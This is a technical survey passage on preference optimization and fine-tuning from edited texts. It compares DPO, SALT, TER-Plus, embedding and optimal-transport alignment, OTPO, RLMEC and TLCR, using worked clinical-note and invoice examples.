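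For edited text, the important question is which pairs are at risk. Earlier work blamed pairs with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to general questions, and found that edit distance didn't predict displacement. Their own measure, the CHES score, ranked the groups of pairs correctly. It adds up the model's internal states over each text, giving H_c for the chosen one and H_r for the rejected one, and calculates

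H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

This score has the form of the entanglement condition with the sign reversed, so a high score means a high risk. It compares how the model represents the texts instead of how many words they share, so a paraphrase that replaces nearly every word could be as risky as a light edit. UltraFeedback doesn't establish how risky very light edits are, because its pairs are separate answers, and even the closest pairs probably differ much more than a text and a doctor's correction of it.

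The score also depends on length. If every internal state were the same vector of length 1, a 100-token original and a 50-token rewrite would score 50 × 100 − 50² = 2,500. A 50-token original expanded to 100 tokens would score 100 × 50 − 100² = −5,000. Real states vary, but Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had the longer text on the rejected side. Editors produce pairs of this shape when they cut invented material from a draft.

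Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Neither remedy is ideal for edits, because the filter discards 95% of the data and the fine-tuning term doesn't always work. In the experiments in *ECHO* (2026), such a term didn't prevent a collapse in which models drift towards a few tokens that were originally much less likely than their preferred ones, typically by a factor of more than 20 million.

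Other recent methods also protect the original's words. *SLIME* (2026) notes that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct. It raises the chosen response's probability and adds a penalty when tokens of the rejected response become extremely unlikely. This penalty would protect "$96" without anyone having to identify it as correct, but it would protect a wrong diagnosis equally. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the displacement comes from a few tokens whose probabilities drop sharply, and reduces it with a term that limits such drops. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead weakens the penalty on tokens when suppressing them would conflict with learning the chosen response.

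### Does the weakness shrink as rewrites grow?

There is a good argument for treating the whole original as rejected when the rewrite is heavy. With β at 0.1, the loss reaches a 90% preference for the rewrite once the log-probability gap between the two texts has grown by about 22. If only one word differs, that word and its replacement have to supply almost all of this change. A replacement that starts at a probability of 0.3 can gain at most 1.2, so the old word has to become about a billion times less likely. With 100 changed tokens in each text, an average change of 0.11 per token is enough, or about 12% in each token's probability. Berger and colleagues make a related point about IPO, which is that when two translations share a long opening, the remaining tokens have to account for the whole gap.

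The same arithmetic weakens the correction. When one wrong diagnosis causes a heavy rewrite, the diagnosis is one token among 100 and gets only a small part of the total push. *TAB-PO* calls this gradient dilution in its own setting, where punctuation and other routine tokens outnumber the few that matter. A heavy rewrite therefore makes rejecting the whole response safer for each correct word but less informative about the mistake. The tokens also don't share the change equally, as the results on sharp drops show.

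Mishra and colleagues came closest to measuring a crossing point when they compared DPO and SALT on summaries of clinical notes. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 either corrected a small model's drafts or inserted errors into good reference summaries, in which case the unaltered references served as the chosen texts. GPT-4 edited more lightly. The overlap column gives ROUGE-L between the two texts of a pair, where 1 means identical. A model graded factual accuracy, and two medical students compared 50 summaries from each method with those from plain fine-tuning.

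| Editor and task | Trained model | Overlap | Accuracy grade, DPO | Accuracy grade, SALT | Wins over fine-tuning, DPO | Wins over fine-tuning, SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, inserted errors | GPT-2 | 0.84 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-4, inserted errors | Llama 2 | 0.84 | 6.71 | 6.82 | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4, corrected drafts | GPT-2 | 0.71 | 4.34 | 4.48 | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5, inserted errors | GPT-2 | 0.52 | 4.24 | 4.04 | 62% | 44% |
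| GPT-3.5, inserted errors | Llama 2 | 0.52 | 6.61 | 6.54 | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, corrected drafts | GPT-2 | 0.50 | 4.44 | 4.12 | 66% | 53% |

SALT has the higher accuracy grade in every row with light edits, and DPO has it in every row with heavy edits. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's sentence-level changes, which make the alignment less accurate and so add noise to SALT's labels. The results are consistent with the better method changing somewhere between an overlap of 0.5 and 0.7, but the two editors also differed in skill, as GPT-4 followed its instructions better and made more useful edits. The differences are small for a test set of 128 notes, and SALT has the higher ROUGE-L score in two of the three heavy settings.

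Even the single judgement that DPO relies on was doubtful here. In a small check of the corrected drafts, a doctor and two medical students preferred GPT-4's version only 27% of the time and GPT-3.5's 33%. If those figures held for the whole dataset, most of the preference labels would favour the worse draft.

Another experiment suggests that DPO gets worse as the two texts become less similar. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts as the rejected texts. The preferred texts came from the stronger GPT-4-turbo, which revised each answer for one dataset and wrote its own from scratch for another. The revisions shared 43% of their vocabulary with the originals, while the fresh answers shared 24%.

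The table shows the average change in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, a loss proposed in the same paper, separately raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers the probability of the rejected text, so a model can't minimize it by lowering both.

| Chosen text | DPO | Fine-tuning on the chosen text | APO-zero |
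|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the model's answer | −1.68 and +2.77 | −0.91 and +0.92 | +2.93 and +4.39 |
| Fresh answer by the same editor | −6.94 and −4.40 | +0.49 and +2.73 | −2.72 and −12.02 |

The same strong model wrote both sets of chosen texts, so a difference in model ability can't explain the result. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between the texts, and two separate answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality. Heavy rewrites often introduce such differences too, through paraphrase and reordering.

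This seems to conflict with the advice of Razin and colleagues to use clearly distinct pairs, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity in meaning as an important cause of displacement. But that advice addresses a different problem. Displacement is worst when the model represents the two texts alike, while irrelevant differences train the model on changes that didn't make the rewrite better. The ideal pair would differ a lot in quality and little in anything else. APO-zero's strong result on revisions suggests that a loss that keeps the chosen text's probability up can work well with similar pairs.

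The summarization results in the work on user edits fit the pessimistic view. DPO did worse than fine-tuning with the strong user's nearly complete rewrites and better with the weak user's partial ones. In the email task, where users changed much less, DPO did better with both users. But the weak user's edits also left more preferences unmet, and under the theory fine-tuning should struggle when that happens, so edit size isn't the only explanation.

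None of these studies measures the crossing point. Measuring it would require sorting one editor's corrections of one model's drafts by edit ratio into groups of equal size, then training a model on each group separately with SALT, DPO and fine-tuning. The groups would also need similar shares of real errors. Otherwise, the effect of heavy editing would again be mixed with the effect of bad drafts.

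### Leaving the original out

Fine-tuning on the rewrite alone doesn't label the original as good or bad, so it can't penalize words that weren't wrong, and it doesn't need a diff. In the experiments above, it beat DPO on the two most heavily rewritten datasets, the strong user's summaries and the fresh answers by GPT-4-turbo.

The main drawback of fine-tuning on the rewrite is that nothing discourages the original mistake, and the translation results show that the mistake can even become more likely. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to copy whatever the editor added, including facts the model could not have known. DPO shares this problem because it is also meant to raise the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. Adding a preference loss to fine-tuning gave the best results on translation and on the heavily rewritten summaries, so the rejected text seems useful when a separate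 loss term raises the probability of the rewrite.

Both methods assume that the rewrite is good. One could instead judge the result directly, regardless of which words the editor changed. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) does this for grammar correction. Its model, SURE, takes the faulty sentence and a proposed correction and scores the correction as a whole. It also learns to score grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning separately. During training, it predicts whether a correction has resolved each marked error, rather than whether the marked words have changed.

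SURE was trained on 2,400 pairs of corrections on which three language models all agreed. Ryu and colleagues then compared its choices with human judgements. When one system had rewritten a sentence freely and the other had made conventional edits, SURE's choice matched the human judgement 73.3% of the time. ERRANT, a standard measure that compares edits with those in a reference correction, matched it only 39.8% of the time. This is worse than guessing, partly because ERRANT counts a valid rewrite as a mismatch.

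In a separate comparison, including rewrites in training raised agreement on mixed pairs from 77.2% to 79.2% but lowered it from 61.0% to 58.8% on pairs where both corrections were conventional. A judge that accepts free rewriting may become less sensitive to small differences between careful edits.

Ryu and colleagues used SURE for evaluation, not to train a corrector. A similar judge could check each rewrite before DPO treats it as better, which would have been useful for the clinical summaries whose "improved" versions the annotators disliked. It could also score a model's new responses for reinforcement learning, so that training wouldn't have to penalize the old draft. But SURE judges single English sentences, where a reader can check faithfulness by comparing two lines. For a clinical note, the judge would also need the conversation with the patient and any records the doctor consulted.

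## Can matching by meaning find the words that were really wrong?

A diff compares only spelling and order, so it flags correct text that an editor has moved or reworded. Several methods keep the word-by-word labels but accept more kinds of match, such as moved phrases, synonyms and words with similar meanings. This should remove many of the false flags, but the methods may also match a real error to a word in the rewrite and so fail to flag it.

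### Moved blocks, stems and synonyms

Translation edit rate (TER) adds one operation, the shift, to the diff. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) count moving a run of neighboring words as one edit, regardless of how long the run is or how far it moves. TER is the number of edits divided by the length of the reference text, which here is the rewrite.

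When the sentences about blood pressure and the tablet swap places, an ordinary diff needs 20 edits and flags at least ten correct words. TER needs one shift, after which all 20 words match, so its edit rate is 1/20, or 5%, and it flags no words.

Finding the best set of shifts is too slow, so the program repeatedly applies the shift that removes the most insertions, deletions and substitutions, until no shift removes any. The moved words must match the rewrite exactly. The program accepts a shift that removes only one other edit, even though the shift itself counts as one, because Snover and colleagues found that such shifts usually improve the alignment. A related measure by Leusch, Ueffing and Ney (2006) also allows block moves but can be computed exactly, in time that grows with the square of the text length.

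Moving words can also hide an error. An editor changed the false note "Patient reports no chest pain" to "Patient has no allergies and reports chest pain". An ordinary diff makes this change in four edits and flags "reports" as wrong. TER can also make it in four, by moving "reports" to the right of "no" and inserting "has", "allergies" and "and". This correctly removes the flag from "reports", but now every word of the original counts as correct, including the "no" that made it false.

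Shifts don't help with paraphrase. In an example from Snover and colleagues, a translation begins "this week the Saudis denied" and the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week". A shift accounts for the different position of "this week", but "the Saudis" still counts as two substitutions.

*Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?* (Snover, Madnani and colleagues, 2009) introduced TER-Plus, an extension of TER that also matches words with the same stem, synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus, and phrases from a table of paraphrases. The table comes from a million pairs of Arabic and English sentences, and two English phrases count as paraphrases if they translate the same Arabic phrase. The developers tuned the penalty for each operation so that scores would agree with people's ratings of how well a translation conveys the meaning. On test sentences, the strength of the correlation with those ratings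 was 0.61 for TER and 0.79 for TER-Plus.

A measure can improve as a score for whole sentences and still label the wrong words. Le, Lecouteux and Besacier (2016), in *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features*, turned TER-Plus alignments into labels. They marked exact, stem and synonym matches as good, and substitutions, paraphrases and extra words as bad. Here is what that rule does to "patient takes one aspirin daily", which the user changed to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin":

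| Word in the original | Diff | TER-Plus | Wrong, given the text before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes | flagged | good (same stem as "take") | yes, the negation is missing |
| one | flagged | flagged | no |
| daily | flagged | flagged | no |

TER-Plus produces this alignment because a stem match carries no penalty. Three missing words at 1.43 each and two extra words at 0.26 each give a total penalty of 4.81, compared with 6.24 for the diff's alignment. The result is worse for training than the plain diff, because the only word that was really wrong loses its flag and the two words that were fine keep theirs.

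TER-Plus also barely helps match "The patient is not taking aspirin any more" with "She has stopped aspirin". A thesaurus doesn't list "she" as a synonym of "the patient". Even if the paraphrase table paired "is not taking" with "has stopped", the rule used by Le and colleagues would still mark the matched phrase as bad. In their example, it flags "important" because the post-edit has "its importance".

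There is some reason for that caution. Among the pairs to which the table gave a probability above 0.9, Snover and colleagues found "my parents" and "my father". TER-Plus computes the cost of a paraphrase as follows, using the published settings and replacing any negative result with zero:

cost = −0.23 + e × (−0.15 log P − 0.08 P + 0.18)

P is the probability of the paraphrase, and e is the penalty the edits would get without it. Changing "parents" to "father" is one substitution, so e is 1.56. At P = 0.9 the formula gives about −0.04, so the change gets no penalty, even though it could be a serious error in a family medical history.

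The penalties also depend on which human judgement developers tune them to match. Stem and synonym matches carry no penalty when the target is a rating of meaning or fluency. When the target is the amount of correction a translation needs, the penalty is 0.90 for a stem match and 0.75 for a synonym match, about half the penalty for a substitution. Snover and colleagues attribute the stem penalty to the need to correct wrong word endings.

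One way to keep that information is to compute two scores. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) computes TER on full word forms and again on stems alone. If the stem score is much better, most of the errors are in the endings.

### Correcting the tags in HJQE

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) had experts mark bad words in machine translations and found that most of the words the diff flagged were acceptable. They also tried to repair the labels automatically, using two methods described in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*.

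Their tag refinement starts from the words the diff flagged. A program matches words and phrases in the translation with their counterparts in the corrected text, wherever they appear. The researchers then replace each flagged phrase with its counterpart and use a language model to measure how much the perplexity changes. Perplexity is lower when the wording is more predictable. If it changes by less than 1, they remove the flag.

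In the Chinese sentence that means "I am so happy to be asked to speak here", the diff had flagged the words for "I am so happy" because they had moved, and the words for "asked" and "speak" because they had been replaced. The TER program that produced the tags probably ran without shifts, since a single shift would have matched the moved words exactly. Refinement removes the flags from "I am so happy", where perplexity doesn't change, and from "speak", where it changes by 0.47. But it keeps the flag on "asked" because the new word changes perplexity by 10.89, even though the experts had accepted "asked" as a synonym.

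The tree-based method doesn't use the diff's flags. It parses the translation into nested phrases, replaces each phrase with its counterpart, and divides the change in perplexity by the number of words. It then flags the non-overlapping phrases whose replacement lowers perplexity most per word. In the example of the Cossack leader who was "bumped on the hook", replacing the four Chinese words for that phrase lowers perplexity by 101, or 25 per word. Including the passive marker before them gives the same total but only 20 per word, so the method flags the four words as a unit. Flagging them together also prevents chance matches inside the phrase.

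Yang and colleagues applied both methods to the large dataset they had built from independent human translations, and trained error detectors on the corrected tags, with or without further training on the expert marks. The table shows the Matthews correlation with the experts' marks on new sentences:

| Tags on the large dataset | German, these tags only | German, then expert marks | Chinese, these tags only | Chinese, then expert marks |
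|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large dataset | – | 0.263 | – | 0.386 |
| Diff | 0.095 | 0.248 | 0.152 | 0.391 |
| Tag refinement | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.194 | 0.404 |
| Tree-based | 0.089 | 0.277 | 0.215 | 0.413 |

Correcting the tags gives a modest improvement. With the expert marks added, the better method gains 0.029 over the diff for German and 0.022 for Chinese. But the corrected tags are a poor substitute for expert judgement. For Chinese, millions of them produce a correlation of only 0.215, while 7,000 expert-marked sentences produce 0.386.

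Translators also graded the two detectors' output on a five-point scale. The better detector averaged 3.47 for German and 3.81 for Chinese, compared with 2.86 and 2.96 for the other. This comparison overstates the benefit of correcting tags, because the better detector had also trained on experts' marks, while the other had trained on marks from the diff.

Yang and colleagues blame some failures on wrong phrase matches and on perplexity changes that are too small. The second problem is a weakness of the approach, because perplexity measures how predictable words are, not what they mean. "The tumor has grown" and "The tumor has shrunk" are both ordinary sentences, so the change in perplexity may be so small that the method removes the flag from a dangerous mistake.

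### Matching with embeddings

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word or a longer piece of text. Models such as BERT compute a contextual embedding for each token, which depends on the rest of the sentence, so "cold" gets one vector in "a cold morning" and another in "caught a cold". The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

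*BERTScore* (2019) uses these similarities to compare two texts. It matches every token with the most similar token in the other text, regardless of position. Suppose a note says "mild headache today" and the editor changes it to "slight headache, nausea". With invented but plausible similarities, and leaving out the comma, the comparison looks like this:

| | slight | headache | nausea |
|---|---|---|---|
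| mild | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| headache | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| today | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best matches for the original's words score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, an average of 0.63. For the rewrite's words they score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, an average of 0.70. BERTScore combines the two averages:

F = 2 × 0.63 × 0.70 / (0.63 + 0.70) ≈ 0.67

An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. Turning the matches into labels requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, "mild" and "headache" lose their flags and "today" keeps its own, which seems right if the editor preferred "slight" as a matter of taste.

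Greedy matching, which pairs each word with the one closest to it in meaning, has two drawbacks for labelling. Several words can be matched to the same partner, as "headache" and "nausea" are here. And a word gets only one partner even if its meaning is spread over several. *WRDScore* (2024) raises the second objection using two names from computer programs, "calculateTotalAmount" and "computeAggregateValue", and argues for a soft alignment that can divide a word's match among several words.

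Long texts also produce chance matches, because a ten-sentence note nearly always contains a similar word somewhere. A program can limit these by computing one embedding per sentence, pairing the most similar sentences, and matching tokens only within each pair. The swapped sentences about blood pressure and the tablet would then each be paired with their identical copy. The sentence about a chest scan and the unrelated one about a nurse would probably stay unpaired, so matches on "the" and "in" couldn't make half of a deleted sentence look approved.

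Embeddings also make this step more reliable than pairing by shared word sequences, which failed on the two versions of the aspirin sentence. Those versions should usually have similar embeddings because both are about a patient and aspirin. But strict one-to-one pairing fails when an editor splits or merges sentences. If "She has diabetes. She takes metformin" becomes "She takes metformin for diabetes", one of the original sentences is left unmatched even though the rewrite keeps both facts. Allowing groups of neighboring sentences to match would fix this, but it would also create more ways to match wrongly.

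### Why some words should stay unmatched

Optimal transport is a method for matching all the words at once. Each word in the original holds one unit of weight, and each word in the rewrite can receive one. Moving weight between dissimilar words costs more. If the cost is 1 minus the similarity, the cheapest complete plan for the headache note is:

- "mild" to "slight", at a cost of 0.2;
- "headache" to "headache", at a cost of 0.1;
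- "today" to "nausea", at a cost of 0.9.

The total is 1.2. The last match makes no sense, but ordinary optimal transport has to move all the weight, and no better match is available.

Unbalanced optimal transport can leave weight where it is and add a penalty instead. If the penalty is 0.3 for each unmatched word on either side, leaving both "today" and "nausea" unmatched adds 0.6 to the total, while matching them to each other adds 0.9. The method therefore correctly leaves the two words unmatched, and the total falls to 0.9.

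A flat fee makes each of these matches all or nothing. A smoother version charges very little for a small amount of unmatched weight and increasingly more as the amount grows, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the three pairs above, the best amount to move is then

amount = e^(−cost / 2ε)

where ε sets how expensive it is to leave weight unmatched. With ε = 0.2, "mild" sends 0.61 of its unit to "slight", "headache" sends 0.78 to "headache", and "today" sends 0.11 to "nausea". (The formula is this simple only because no other pair in this small example is worth using.) The unmatched remainder, 0.39 for "mild", 0.22 for "headache" and 0.89 for "today", could serve as a soft version of the diff's flag.

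### Giving shared content more weight

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) uses unbalanced transport in DPO to do the reverse, giving more weight to tokens that have a counterpart in the other response. The method, OTPO, measures distances between the model's own internal states for the tokens, computes a transport plan, and multiplies each token's contribution to the DPO loss by the amount of weight the plan moves for it. It then scales the weights so that each response's total equals the length of the shorter response.

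In the headache example, scaling the amounts above to a total of 3 gives "headache" a weight of 1.57 in both texts. "Mild" and "slight" get 1.22, while "today" and "nausea" get 0.21. With these weights, "nausea", the symptom the editor added, counts least, and the change of wording between "mild" and "slight" counts almost six times as much. OTPO's additional smoothing term would make the weights more even.

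The rationale fits the data that Li and colleagues had in mind. Most of their pairs are two separate answers from the same model. If both answers to a question about the capital of France mention Paris, that part probably addresses the question, and the rest may be filler. Li and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

But content that both answers share can't be the reason a judge preferred one of them, and both answers can share a mistake. The method also doesn't pick out the important words very cleanly in the printed example. The highest weight in the chosen answer is 1.48, for the opening "The", and the comma after "Paris" gets slightly more weight than "Paris" itself.

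SALT and FIGA assume the opposite, that an editor's changes carry the information. This is more convincing for edited text, because the editor read the draft and chose what to change. In a light edit, shared words nearly cancel in DPO anyway, so OTPO would put most of its fixed total weight on words that teach the model little. In a heavy paraphrase, it would emphasize the synonyms that weren't mistakes. Its low weight on new material could still be useful when a doctor adds facts the model had no way of knowing. But if the doctor adds nausea that the patient did mention, the same low weight would play down the model's omission.

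OTPO did improve general chat models. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model, the win rates after correcting for length were:

| Model and training data | Before training | DPO | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22.92% | 48.14% | 53.37% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 22.92% | 27.91% | 29.64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 17.97% | 26.02% | 26.97% |
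| Llama 3.2 3B, HelpSteer2 | 17.97% | 19.99% | 20.50% |

In a summarization test with 256 cases, OTPO's summaries beat the base model's 71.9% of the time and DPO's 54.7%. Two human experts also compared answers to 50 questions. They preferred OTPO's answers to the base model's in 62% and 64% of cases, compared with 46% and 50% for DPO, but they often disagreed with each other.

Most of the largest gain has little to do with matching tokens. Li and colleagues raised the first row's win rate from 48.14% to 52.60%, which is 85% of the improvement, just by making the total weights of the two responses equal, without looking at meaning. A simpler weighting by cosine similarity reached 53.28%, almost the same as OTPO.

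In the same setting, OTPO lowered accuracy on the grade-school math test GSM8K from 75.6% before training to 70.5%, while DPO kept it at 75.0%. Two other methods that balance length had similar drops, so the matching probably didn't cause the decline. With HelpSteer2, OTPO didn't lower the math score.

Li and colleagues didn't test pairs made by editing. To use transport on such pairs, someone could weight tokens by the unmatched remainder instead, so that "today" counts more than "mild", but the labels would still be only as good as the similarities.

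### "Confirms" and "denies"

Similarity fails most seriously when a small difference reverses the meaning. In two examples from Yao and colleagues, the model drafted a note containing only "chest pain". One patient had told the doctor the pain was still there, and the user changed the note to "Confirms chest pain". The other had said no, and the user changed it to "Denies chest pain".

The two edited versions probably have very similar embeddings, though Yao and colleagues didn't compute them for these notes. Embedding models learn from the contexts of words, and "confirms" and "denies" appear before the same symptoms. Averaging similarity across words further obscures the difference. If the two verbs had a similarity of only 0.5 and the other words matched perfectly, the three-word notes would still score 0.83. In a 20-word sentence, one completely mismatched word leaves an average of 0.95.

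Suppose a model writes "Confirms chest pain" for the patient who said no, and the doctor corrects the verb. The diff correctly flags "Confirms". If an embedding match removes the flag, SALT treats the word as approved and trains the model to report pain that the patient denied. FIGA would do less harm, because it ignores kept words in the original. Any method that clears flags by similarity should probably also leave the cleared words out of the loss.

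Numbers and names, which are often the most important words to correct, raise the same problem. "5 mg" and "50 mg" occur in similar sentences, as do "penicillin" and "sulfa" in a list of allergies.

It is hard to say how often aligners miss such changes. The closest evidence comes from *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (Wei, Utsuro and Nagata, 2022), which covers links between a source text and its faulty translation. The paper notes that older statistical aligners rely on the two sentences having the same meaning. On links in translations that contained errors, FastAlign, which the HJQE researchers used, had an F1 score of 0.83 for German and 0.74 for Chinese. AWESoME, which matches embeddings by optimal transport, scored 0.89 and 0.81.

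An aligner can score well on this test without detecting any errors, because it is supposed to link a mistranslated word to its source word. If the source says "white" and the translation has the Chinese word for "black", the correct answer is to link the two. Wei and colleagues therefore train a separate model to identify the bad words. Even with a perfect aligner, it would be wrong to clear a flag whenever two words align. None of these studies counts how many reversed negations or altered numbers a similarity threshold would let through.

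A simple safeguard is to require exact matches for numbers, names and negations. Yao and colleagues suggest limiting the alignment to medical entities or jargon. That would help with drug names but not here, because the entity in both notes is "chest pain". A list of opposites would catch "confirms" and "denies" but could never be complete. A better test of a paraphrase is whether each sentence implies the other, and the two chest-pain notes clearly fail it. A program still has to apply the test, but it would be judging meaning rather than whether words appear in similar contexts.

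### Using edit ratio and similarity together

One can also keep the diff and use similarity only to decide how far to trust it. If the edit ratio is high and the two texts are very similar in meaning, the editor probably paraphrased or rearranged the text, so the flags deserve little weight. If the edit ratio is high and similarity is low, the content probably changed. When the edit ratio is low, the diff is usually reliable enough to use as it is. In the examples below, the edit ratio is on the original and the similarity is a guess:

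| Original and rewrite | Edit ratio | Likely similarity | What the test suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient is not taking aspirin any more" → "She has stopped aspirin" | 88% | high | paraphrase | paraphrase |
| Chest scan → nurse giving a vaccine | 58% | low | changed content | changed content |
| "Confirms chest pain" → "No pain in the chest" | 67% | high | paraphrase | reversed meaning |
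| One wrong diagnosis and the treatment that follows from it | 70% | low | changed content | one error, 13 innocent tokens |
| A draft with 14 invented tokens out of 20 | 70% | low | changed content | 14 errors |

The test works only if the two measures give different information, and in practice they may not. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked 30 people to adapt ten summaries of Wikipedia articles for children or busy managers. They compared the original and edited summaries by BERTScore and by edit distance in tokens. The correlation between the two measures was −0.92 for the human edits and −0.99 for edits by GPT-4o.

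With a correlation of −0.92, edit distance accounts for about 85% of the variation in BERTScore within each person's edits. Heavily edited summaries therefore nearly always had a low BERTScore, even though the task was to change the style. This is partly because some participants cut sentences, which removed content. Unedited summaries also strengthen the simulated correlation, because they have an edit distance of 0 and a BERTScore of exactly 1. Still, a fixed threshold on each measure would rarely find the pairs with high edit distance and high similarity that the test is meant to identify.

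Looking for pairs that are more similar in meaning than their edit distance predicts might work better, as might comparing matched sentences instead of whole texts. Neither BERTScore nor edit distance is much of a guide to quality on its own. Participants' ratings of how well the original summary suited its audience correlated at only 0.37 with BERTScore and −0.32 with edit distance.

No thresholds would separate the last two rows of the table, because in both drafts most of the flagged text means something different from what replaced it. The treatment for one disease isn't a paraphrase of the treatment for another, so a good measure of meaning should give the two a low similarity.

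The invoice is a smaller example of the same limit. A lenient match might treat "12" and "15" as similar and so clear the wrong quantity along with the subtotal, tax and total. Requiring exact numbers would flag all four again. Separating the wrong quantity from the figures calculated from it requires checking each figure against the order and the preceding text in the original, rather than against its replacement.

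## Can a model's own probabilities show where the error lies?

A diff compares two finished texts, so it can't show that "$96" is right after "12 units at $8". A language model's probabilities can, at least in principle, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. To find the error, we can give a model the correction and the original text up to a certain token, then measure the probability it gives that token. The correction should make a real mistake much less likely, but it should barely change the probability of a token that merely follows from an earlier mistake.

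The usual score for a token is

A = log p(token | prompt, correction, original so far) − log p(token | prompt, original so far)

Both probabilities come from the same model, and training makes tokens with a negative score less likely. The table shows the scores for the invoice with the wrong quantity, using probabilities invented for illustration. One model calculates each figure from the text before it, and the other tends to copy figures from the rewrite.

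| Token | p without the correction | p with it, model calculates | Score | p with it, model copies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.4 | 0.02 | −3.4 |
| $96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.30 | −1.2 |
| $9.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.35 | −1.0 |
| $105.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −1.2 |

If the model calculates, nearly all the blame falls on the wrong quantity, "12". If it copies from the correction, the three correct figures together get as much blame as the "12". The result therefore depends heavily on how much a real model copies.

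### A model trained to rewrite

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built an early version called RLMEC in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*. They collected wrong solutions to maths and question-answering problems and gave them to Claude 2 along with the correct solutions. Claude 2 found the first wrong step in each, then corrected the solution with as few changes as possible. The researchers trained a smaller model on these examples to make similarly light corrections.

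This rewriting model then scores new solutions. Its prompt contains the question, the correct solution and the solution to be scored. For each token of that solution, the researchers take the probability P that the rewriting model would write it next, and compute

reward = P − 0.5, limited to between −0.1 and 0 if the solution is wrong, and to between 0 and 0.5 if it is right

In a wrong solution, a token with P = 0.02 would get a penalty of −0.48, but the limit reduces it to −0.1. A token with P = 0.45 gets −0.05, and a token above 0.5 gets no penalty, so "$96" isn't penalized if the model calculates. The largest penalty is only a fifth of the weight that FIGA puts on a flagged token.

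The fixed threshold of 0.5 is more likely to penalize harmless words. A harmless word with several good alternatives might have P = 0.3 and receive the same −0.1 as the wrong quantity. The difference of logarithms avoids this, because a word with a probability of 0.3 both with and without the correction scores zero. Training on light rewrites should reduce the problem for RLMEC, since a model that has learned to leave correct text alone will usually give a high probability to the words already there.

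It's less clear what happens after an error. In training, the rewriting model always continued from a corrected text. During scoring, it has to continue from "12 units at $8", with "$96" in one part of its prompt and "$120" in another, and it could give either figure the higher probability.

RLMEC still uses a diff in one place, an extra loss that trains the main model to imitate the rewrite. It uses Levenshtein distance to find the new and replaced tokens and gives them more weight than the rest. This is fairly safe because the loss penalizes nothing in the original. RLMEC uses probabilities instead of a diff when it penalizes tokens in the original.

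The imitation loss turns out to do most of the work. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on two question-answering tests (ECQA and ARC) and two maths tests:

| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLMEC | 76.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 41.3 | 59.1 |
| Imitation only | 77.9 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 61.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level rewards | 78.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 | 61.5 |
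| Full RLMEC | 79.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 62.0 |
| Token-level rewards without imitation | 74.3 | 61.3 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 40.8 |

Imitating the rewrites accounts for 2.0 points of the 2.9-point gain, and placing the rewards on single tokens adds about 0.4 points. Without imitation, the score on GSM8K falls sharply. Chen and colleagues explain that with token rewards alone, the model has to search a huge number of possible solutions for the correct one. FIGA's ablation had similar results.

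*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a later related paper, trains one model both to answer questions and to revise its own attempts, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting model. It then trains that model to answer as it would when revising.

### What averaging over many diffs can fix

A model can also learn to assign blame from diffs alone, without seeing the correction when it scores a text. In *TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, GPT-4 lightly revised the rejected response of each preference pair, with the chosen response as a guide. Levenshtein distance labelled the deleted and replaced tokens of the rejected response negative, the new tokens of the revision positive, and everything else neutral. The researchers then trained a second model, the discriminator, on these labels. From the prompt and the text so far, it estimates the probability D that a token is positive,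 and the token's reward is

r = 2D − 1

A token with D = 0.9 gets 0.8, one with D = 0.5 gets nothing, and one with D = 0.1 gets −0.8.

One can work out what the discriminator should learn. The training target is 1 for a positive label, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one, and the loss is lowest when D equals the average target. Suppose that in a certain context a token is positive a share a of the time and negative a share n of the time. Then

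D = a + 0.5 × (1 − a − n), so r = a − n

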